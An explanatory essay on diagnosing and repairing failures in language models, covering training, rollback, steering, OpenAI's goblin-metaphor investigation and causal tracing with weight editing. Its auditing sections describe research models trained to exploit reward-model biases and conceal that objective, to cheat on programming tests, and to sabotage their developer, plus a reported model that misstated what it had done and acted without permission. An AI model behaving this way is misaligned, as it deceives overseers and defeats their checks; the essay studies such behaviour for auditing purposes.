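# Finding the cause of an AI model's failure and repairing it without new harm

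## How a language model is trained and how it can be changed afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, as do most assistants that answer questions and write software. These models sometimes fail, for example by flattering users or confidently stating falsehoods. The people responsible then have to find the cause (diagnosis) and change something to stop the failure (repair) without damaging what already worked. A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from source code in which an engineer could look for the faulty line, as in an ordinary program, so both tasks start with how developers train these models.

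### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, expressed by a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey with over 100 contributing experts, when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of various connections to improve its performance, and it does this over an immense number of examples. No person picks the value of any single weight, because there are too many. For example, the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, come in sizes of about 7 billion and 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

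When someone types a question, the text enters the first layer as numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on, until the last layer produces the next piece of the answer. The activations differ from question to question, but the weights stay the same for all questions and users until someone changes them.

Repair is difficult in large part because a model's manners and its arithmetic depend on mostly the same weights. Developers do not build a separate part for each. The network finds its own internal patterns during training, and Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

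### The stages of training

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model practises prediction on a very large and varied body of text. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the much smaller Olmo 3 run, the 32-billion-weight model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other on long documents. All three stages together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips.

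Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, a base model also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and toxic language. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, mostly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

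Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trains a pretrained base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The model-written responses matter for repair because a quirk in one model's writing can pass into the training data of the next.

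In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and one or more reward signals score them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses many reward signals at once, covering such things as whether a response is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's behaviour after training. OpenAI says that defining the right set is a difficult question and that each signal "has its quirks".

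A computer can often score responses in mathematics or programming by checking the answer, but developers rely on human judgement for qualities such as politeness or helpfulness. People rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers use thousands of these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model then does the scoring, so no person needs to read each response. *From Tokens To Agents* explains that the usual algorithm also limits the size of each update, because pursuing a high score without restraint can destroy the language model's command of language. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the rankings.

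Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about nine days, and Ettinger and colleagues spent a good part of that time on experiments. For supervised fine-tuning, they ran four versions in parallel, each with a different learning rate, the setting that governs how far the weights move at each step. They say the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is not developed enough to give the best settings for a particular base model, so they have to find them by experiment. They needed these experiments even though they have complete records of their own data and code.

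Training can continue after a product is released. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT‑4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Each involved new post-training, and such an update often combines many small adjustments that the company has tested separately. Developers can therefore change a model's behaviour many times without repeating pretraining.

### Checkpoints

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. According to *Training checkpoints*, a guide for users of the machine-learning software TensorFlow, a checkpoint captures the exact value of all of a model's parameters, which are its weights and a few related numbers. It doesn't describe the calculation that uses them, so it is of little use without the model's code.

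For the first OLMo model, the Allen Institute released more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps, along with tools for inspecting which data the model had seen at each step (*OLMo*, 2024). Anyone can load two neighbouring checkpoints and test whether a behaviour appeared between them. Checkpoints also let a developer return to an earlier version, such as the one users had last month, because it still exists as a file.

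Such openness is rare for leading commercial models. Some companies publish the final weights but not the training data, and others publish neither. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how the most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated. A model's training pipeline is the whole sequence of data, reward signals, settings and stages that produced it, and for most models only the developer can see all of it.

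### Ways of responding to a failure

A product such as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Someone who wants to stop a failure can therefore change the system around a model, the model's weights or activations, or the training of its successor.

| Response | How it works | Do the weights in use change? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer takes the current version out of service and returns users to an earlier one. | Yes, back to an older set |
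| Withholding a release | The developer keeps a new model from users and leaves the current one in place. | No |
| Changed system prompt | The developer rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message. | No |
| Filter outside the model | Separate software checks what goes in or comes out and blocks what it classes as harmful. | No |
| Removing data or a reward signal | The developer takes the suspected cause out of the data or the scoring before the next training. | Only when the newly trained model replaces the old |
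| Further fine-tuning | The developer trains the existing model a little more, on examples of the behaviour it should show. | Yes, possibly all of them |
| Editing weights | Someone calculates new values for the weights that seem to carry a fact or behaviour and writes them in directly. | Yes, a chosen part |
| Steering activations | Software adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs. | No |

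Rolling back an update or withholding a release leaves users with a model whose behaviour is already familiar, but they go without the new version's improvements. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model named GPT‑6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had improved on laziness but was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission, and that it had become worse in both respects. Rollback also requires the developer to control the copies in use. OpenAI did in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT‑4o flatter its users, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for download.

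One case involved several of these responses. From GPT‑5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned such creatures. The company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained the creature words. GPT‑5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the creatures to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back, which shows that the prompt only suppressed the habit and that it remained in the weights.

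Filters also leave the model unchanged, and users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues favour several layers of safeguards over a single one. Further fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers routinely use it to make models safer, usually alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

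Steering is the least familiar of the eight. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use the common method for finding a direction in which to steer. They take prompts that bring out a behaviour, such as concision, and prompts that suppress it, and subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The resulting list of numbers, scaled to a standard length, is the direction *v*. While the model reads and writes, software replaces the activations *h* at one chosen layer with

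*h′ = h + α · n · v*

where *n* adjusts for the fact that activations are larger in some layers than in others, and *α* is the strength, which the operator sets. A negative *α* pushes the behaviour down. Too strong a push in either direction ruins the text. Setting *α* to zero restores the original model exactly, because the weights never moved.

Steering one behaviour in a model can also change others. Ong and colleagues tested this on three models with public weights, steering about 50 behaviours one at a time while a separate model scored the answers on 67. Depending on the model, steering one behaviour significantly affected another in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested. The typical significant shift was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but steering in random directions produced shifts of only about 0.007, so noise does not explain it. The three models are small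 by current standards, and the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

### Knowing the cause and knowing the consequences

The same difficulty arose in an ordinary product update in October 2026, when OpenAI revised GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the average answer on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, about 12 per cent. The new version also made more factual errors than its predecessor of three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT‑5.6 Luna. Its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version of the test.

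OpenAI published the error rates only as a chart, and its release note gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Outsiders therefore cannot weigh that reduction against the errors. The published results also do not show whether the brevity or something else in the update caused the errors.

Someone can know exactly why a model fails without knowing how a change will affect its other behavior. OpenAI identified the reward signal behind the goblins, which was enough to decide what to remove. To find out what else the signal had encouraged, and how a model trained without it would behave, people have to either predict the effects of removing it or remove it and test the result.

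The gap matters for a dispute over whether the developer or an outside body, such as a regulator, should have the final say on corrections to a model. If a sound diagnosis were enough for a good repair, an outside body that had one could simply order the repair. If a repair also takes knowledge of the training pipeline, the outside body would depend on the company it oversees, because the developer has most of that knowledge.

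## What counts as finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A tester may find that this happens only when the user claims to be a nurse. A researcher with the model's weights may find that the answer depends on activations in a few middle layers. The developer may find a batch of fine-tuning examples that contained the wrong dose. All three findings can be correct, and each points to a different repair. Anyone who claims to have found the cause therefore has to state the level they examined, such as the model's behavior, activations or training data.

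### Three levels of diagnosis

Diagnosing the trigger means establishing which prompts, settings and users bring out the failure, and how often. This requires access to the model's answers and something to compare them with, such as an earlier version. The extent matters because a failure that is common in one setting may also occur less often everywhere else, and repairing only that setting would leave the failures elsewhere in place.

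A diagnosis of the mechanism identifies the parts of the model that carry the behaviour, and it requires access to the weights. Researchers usually test a suspected part by intervening on it. For example, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the visible tests. They then replaced the trained model's activations at one layer with the original model's activations on the same input. Doing this at layer 16, for the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's answer, reduced cheating from 72 to 46 per cent. Doing it in the earliest or latest layers left the cheating intact. The activations at layer 16 therefore carry part of the behaviour, but that does not make layer 16 the right place to change the model, as researchers using a related method, causal tracing, have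 found.

Diagnosing the origin of a failure means identifying the data, reward signal or setting in the training pipeline that produced the behaviour. Some tools estimate which training examples contributed to an answer, but they need access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

### Testing a suspected origin

The direct way to test a suspected origin is to repeat the training without it. Call the actual training *T*, the suspected component *x*, and the rate of the failure on a fixed set of prompts *R*. Then

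*effect of x = R(T) − R(T without x)*

If the failure occurs in 8 per cent of answers after the actual training and in 1 per cent after the same training without *x*, then *x* accounts for seven percentage points and something else accounts for the remaining one. If both rates are 8 per cent, removing *x* alone would not have reduced the failure rate, even if *x* looked suspicious in the records.

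*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a small scale. A judge model with a particular trait, such as a preference between elephants and tigers, scored another model's outputs during reinforcement learning, and the trained model could pick up the trait from the scores alone. To find out which part of the score carried it, the researchers had two judges with different traits score every output. They divided the reward *r* in two. The shared part, *c*, is the average of the judges' scores, and the trait part, *s*, is half the gap between them:

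*r = c + α · s*

At *α* = 1 this is the original reward, and at *α* = 0 it lacks only the trait part. In both settings tested, the trained model no longer picked up the trait at *α* = 0 but still learned the required format from the shared part. The trait part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so a developer who looked only at the largest influences on the score would have missed it.

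Developers rarely test a suspected cause by retraining a full-size model without it. If the suspected cause is in the pretraining data, they would have to repeat weeks or months of pretraining. If it is in post-training, the test takes less computing, because they can restart from a checkpoint saved just before it was introduced. But even then, they could use the same chips to train the next model and leave the suspected cause out of that one.

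One extra run may not be enough either, because training results vary by chance. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool. Over repeated runs of the same training, the model cheated in an average of 49.8 per cent of answers, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. With that much variation, a developer would need several runs of each version to detect an effect of a few points.

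The formula can also mislead when causes overlap. If two reward signals would each produce a habit alone, removing only one changes nothing, so the formula gives both an effect of zero. To catch this, a developer would have to remove suspected causes in combination, and ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. If a reward signal influenced that text, removing the signal from the latest run doesn't remove its influence, so the developer has to decide whether "the same training without *x*" means rewriting that data too.

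### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin habit shows how much a developer can learn about a failure's cause without this test. The company's account, published on 29 April 2026, reports no comparison model given the same training without the suspected reward.

The investigation started in November 2025, after the launch of GPT‑5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI got these figures from its own traffic, which outsiders cannot see, but outsiders could still have noticed the habit. *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, in The Indian Express, quotes a user of a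 later model, GPT‑5.5, who found that it could not stop calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. An outsider with access to both the old and new models could also have sent them the same prompts and counted the words.

Mentions rose again with GPT‑5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by the personality users had chosen. The optional Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI again needed its own traffic to calculate the exact shares, though an outsider could have seen a difference by switching the personality on and off. The figures show where the mentions were concentrated, but they don't separate the effect of training from that of the personality's system prompt, which called for "playful use of language". People who chose Nerdy may also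 have asked different questions. The remaining third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt, so they needed another explanation.

To find the origin, OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning records. It used Codex to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. It then checked how each reward signal had scored the two groups. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. No outsider could have done this, because it required the training outputs, the reward signals and their scores.

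Comparing answers to the same task rules out the topic as the explanation. It does not show that the creature words themselves raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have checked by removing the goblin from an answer, leaving the rest unchanged and scoring it again, but it does not describe doing this.

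The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. To make this comparison, an outsider would have needed the intermediate checkpoints or the samples that OpenAI drew from them.

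A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were justified. OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some of the playful answers contained creatures, and model-written answers went into the next round of supervised fine-tuning, making the creatures more common still. This evidence also came from data that only OpenAI holds.

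### Which of OpenAI's conclusions rest on correlation

OpenAI's best-supported claim is that the Nerdy reward encouraged creature words under the Nerdy prompt. The company measured directly that the reward gave higher scores to outputs with these words, and reinforcement learning is designed to make high-scoring outputs more common. It is unknown how much of the rise in creature words came from this reward and how much came from other signals in the same training.

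The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy condition to other conversations is that two rates rose together. Something else in the same run, such as another reward signal or a batch of data, could have raised both. The evidence for the feedback loop is that the fine-tuning data contained creature words, but OpenAI does not report how much those examples changed the model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the spread on a small scale. They told a model to mention a goblin in every answer to everyday questions, then fine-tuned small open models on the answers. When they trained Qwen3-4B under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was almost entirely limited to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 61.9 points higher than the average under other prompts. The result changed when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. The table gives the share of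 answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three persona prompts.

| Training the model received | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin training with no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Goblin training under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The first, then the second | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After persona training alone, goblins appeared in only 0.4 per cent of answers under other prompts. In a model that already had the habit, the same training raised that figure from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. The effect of a training component can therefore depend on what came before it, so a conclusion about a single reward signal is hard to apply to the next model generation.

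For OpenAI's case, the result favours the explanation that creature words had entered the general training before the Nerdy reward spread them further. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT‑5.1. However, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on models with 4 to 8 billion weights and used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning experiment, a model that learned to cheat under a prompt about an expert programmer also cheated in 41.8 to 54.7 per cent of answers under three other prompts, one of which told it not to cheat. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a behaviour that had not already entered the general training, and OpenAI's explanation remains plausible but untested.

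### The repair, and why GPT‑5.5 got only an instruction

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT‑5.4, and that model then mentioned creatures less often. The drop confirms that the personality's prompt elicited the mentions, but it doesn't show whether the reward signal contributed, because the model's weights didn't change.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data too late for GPT‑5.5, which was already in training. Although that model never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction to that tool's prompt. Unlike removing a reward signal, which affects only later training, adding an instruction takes effect at once.

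Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found this instruction, which was part of the repair, in the Codex files that OpenAI had published on GitHub. The instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, the same creatures that turned up in the search of the fine-tuning data.

An instruction may also fail to suppress a trained habit completely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. With a prompt to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2 per cent, while the original model accepted none.

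A later model without the goblins would only weakly support OpenAI's diagnosis, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together, and each new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways. This hardly matters for the repair, since both changes are easy to make and the goblins aren't useful. It would matter if the suspected reward also did something useful, because the developer would then want to know whether filtering the data alone was enough.

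### Blind audits of a model with a hidden objective

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its answer to the goblin question. To test how well a method of diagnosis works, researchers therefore plant a cause themselves and see whether people who do not know it can find it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the first group had done.

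Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the recipe, which they repeated on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The training had three stages:

- The model trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models like chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations at the end of an answer.
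- Further training rewarded the model for exploiting these biases. The researchers held some biases back at this point, to see whether the model would exploit them without direct practice. In the replication it did, which suggests that it had learned to aim for whatever reward models like and had not just memorised a list of quirks.
- The last stage trained the model not to reveal this objective under questioning.

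In the original experiment, three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data was also an unusually direct clue because it contained documents that described the model's biases outright, which real training data seldom does.

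Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses the small number of human teams by giving the same task to AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data, which one human team lacked, were key to success. Anthropic cautions that it used this same task while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

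An outsider's success also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned to hide its biases. Marks and colleagues found two ways to get hints by prompting alone. When they made the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases, and when they made it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4 per cent did. In the replication, both methods worked before the last stage of training but almost never afterwards. The replication's researchers found an internal pattern that was active whenever the model exploited one of the biases, but they ran no blind test and are unsure whether an auditor would have understood it.

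### A benchmark of 56 models

Testing tools on a single model cannot show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, also from Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviours, among them flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They made four versions of each behaviour, using two methods to implant it and two to train the model not to confess it. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before the training against confession, and on about 2 per cent after the stronger method was used.

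An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It did best, at 58.0 per cent, with a tool in which a second model wrote many varied text openings for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some of the easier models but did worse than ordinary chat on the hardest.

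The agent often had the evidence but did not use it. In one model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, a tool for reading activations picked out a pattern related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then often confessed to faults it did not have. Agents with that tool succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of attempts.

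The best tools don't need the model's weights, which seems to help outsiders, but continuing raw text requires access that ordinary chat products don't offer. The benchmark also left out searches of the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier experiment. To succeed, the agent had to name the behaviour but not work out how the researchers had produced it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can find a behaviour's trigger and extent, but not its origin.

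How the researchers trained a model affected the results about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Nobody knows which version most resembles a commercial model with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their models may be easier than real cases, because they implanted each behaviour deliberately and narrowly, while a real one may emerge more diffusely from training as a whole.

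Implants also vary in strength. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the benchmark's models, using criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right that there is little to find, at least on such prompts.

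False alarms also matter, because an audit that flags healthy models would be of little use to anyone deciding on a repair. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure, in which a person works with an automated agent, on five models. The procedure identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

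## Why locating a behaviour in a model does not show where to change it

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 16 of a small model, it cheated less often. The obvious next step would be to change the weights at that layer. Researchers have tested this kind of repair most thoroughly on facts, such as which city a landmark is in, because a program can easily check whether an edit has changed the answer.

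### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations that carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and software records the activations at every layer and token.
- In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
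- In the restored run, the software keeps the noise but puts back one recorded activation, at one layer and one token, and lets the rest of the calculation continue.

If the right answer comes back, the restored activation carried enough information to produce it. The size of this indirect effect is

*indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)*

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If the noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to 0.01 and one restored activation brings it back to 0.41, the effect is 0.40. Repeating the third run for every layer and token produces a map of where the fact matters.

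Meng and colleagues mapped 1,000 facts in GPT‑2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, mattered far more than the attention modules, which move information between tokens.

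### Editing the weights that tracing picks out

The same researchers then built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for rewriting a fact at such a place. It treats one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward module as a look-up table. The input *k* is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the output *v = W·k* is a list that represents the subject's properties.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first works out *k\**, the input that stands for the Space Needle, by averaging over many short texts that end with the name. It then searches for an output *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it replaces *W* with

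*W′ = W + (v\* − W·k\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the inputs that *W* usually receives. Multiplying *W′* by *k\** gives exactly *v\**, and the terms with *C* keep changes to other stored facts small.

ROME changes one layer for one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (MEMIT), which spreads many edits over a range of layers. For GPT‑J, a model with 6 billion weights, they used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT‑J gave the new answer in 96.7 per cent of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9 per cent.

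MEMIT causes damage when someone uses it repeatedly to edit one fact at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test of this on GPT‑J with 2,000 facts. The model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse as the edits accumulated.

Both methods rely on the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. Researchers who accept this assumption can also argue in reverse that a successful edit shows they found the right place. The assumption is still part of current practice. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes the standard recipe as finding the computation behind a fact, calculating the output it should produce, and updating the weights to match.

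### Tracing does not predict which edits succeed

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT‑J completed correctly and traced each one. Many of the facts appeared to sit outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and scored each edit as

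*rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)*

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

In GPT‑J, editing a layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, where ROME edits the model by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

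One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and other tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

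Tracing was most informative in an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but even there it added only about 3 points. The main finding also held in GPT‑2 XL, with a second set of facts, with another method of locating facts, and when the researchers scored edits by how little they disturbed neighbouring facts. The last result means that tracing didn't identify the layers where an edit would do the least damage either.

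Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, tracing correctly shows where information travels during a calculation, but not necessarily where a change would alter the result. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their evidence comes from short factual sentences in English and models of up to 6 billion weights, which are small today.

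### Two repairs that no test of the fault can tell apart

A model with three weights makes the problem easier to see. An input *x* produces an internal value *h*, which feeds two outputs:

*h = w1·x, y = w2·h, z = w3·h*

With *x* = 1, *w1* = 2, *w2* = 3 and *w3* = 5, the internal value is 2, and the outputs are *y* = 6 and *z* = 10. Suppose *y* should be 9 and *z* is already correct.

Causal tracing works on this model. Setting the input to 0 makes *h* and *y* 0, and restoring *h* to 2 brings *y* back to 6, so *h* carries everything that *y* depends on. An engineer could change either the weight into *h* or the weight from *h* to *y*.

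| Change | *h* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Set *w1* to 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Set *w2* to 4.5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

Both changes remove the fault and give *y* = 9*x* for every input, so no test of *y* can distinguish them. But changing *w1* also makes *z* wrong. To choose correctly, the engineer has to measure *z* or know that it also depends on *h*.

The correct change depends on what *z* should be. If *z* had also been too low and should have been 15, changing *w1* would have repaired both outputs, while changing *w2* would have left *z* wrong. Tracing *y* gives the same result whether or not *z* is wrong. In a real language model, almost every later calculation can use what an early layer produces, so there are too many outputs like *z* to list.

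### When random places work as well

Producing toxic text is more like the failures developers usually need to repair than naming the wrong city is. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They collected about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that GPT‑2 XL tended to continue with toxic text. Causal tracing placed the behaviour mainly in the first six layers. The researchers then applied MEMIT-style edits, either to layers chosen by tracing or to random ones, to make the model give a stock refusal. In the table below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a rise suggests damage to its command of language.

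| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several, chosen by tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several, chosen at random | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Editing randomly chosen layers reduced toxicity much more than editing the layers picked out by tracing, for almost the same rise in perplexity. However, the random edits sometimes made the text degenerate, and GPT‑3.5 rated the answers from the tracing-guided edits as more coherent.

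Tracing was more useful when Das and colleagues only deleted the toxic continuation, by lowering the probability of its first word, and did not write in a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22 per cent of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102, while deletion in random early layers left 19 per cent toxic, with a perplexity of 126. Tracing therefore helped limit the damage to fluency but did not remove more toxicity. The study used one old model and did not check how the edits affected other prompts.

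Results like these weaken the argument that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2024) tested that argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted techniques for training a whole model towards wanted behaviour to find the best possible edit at a given place. In their example, the best edits at random places worked as well as training the full model. A successful edit at a suspected place is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless the researchers also look for the best edits at other places.

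Researchers rarely have an independent record of where a model stores something, and comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget, addresses this by choosing which weights will hold new knowledge before training the model on it. Researchers can then compare a method's results with the known location.

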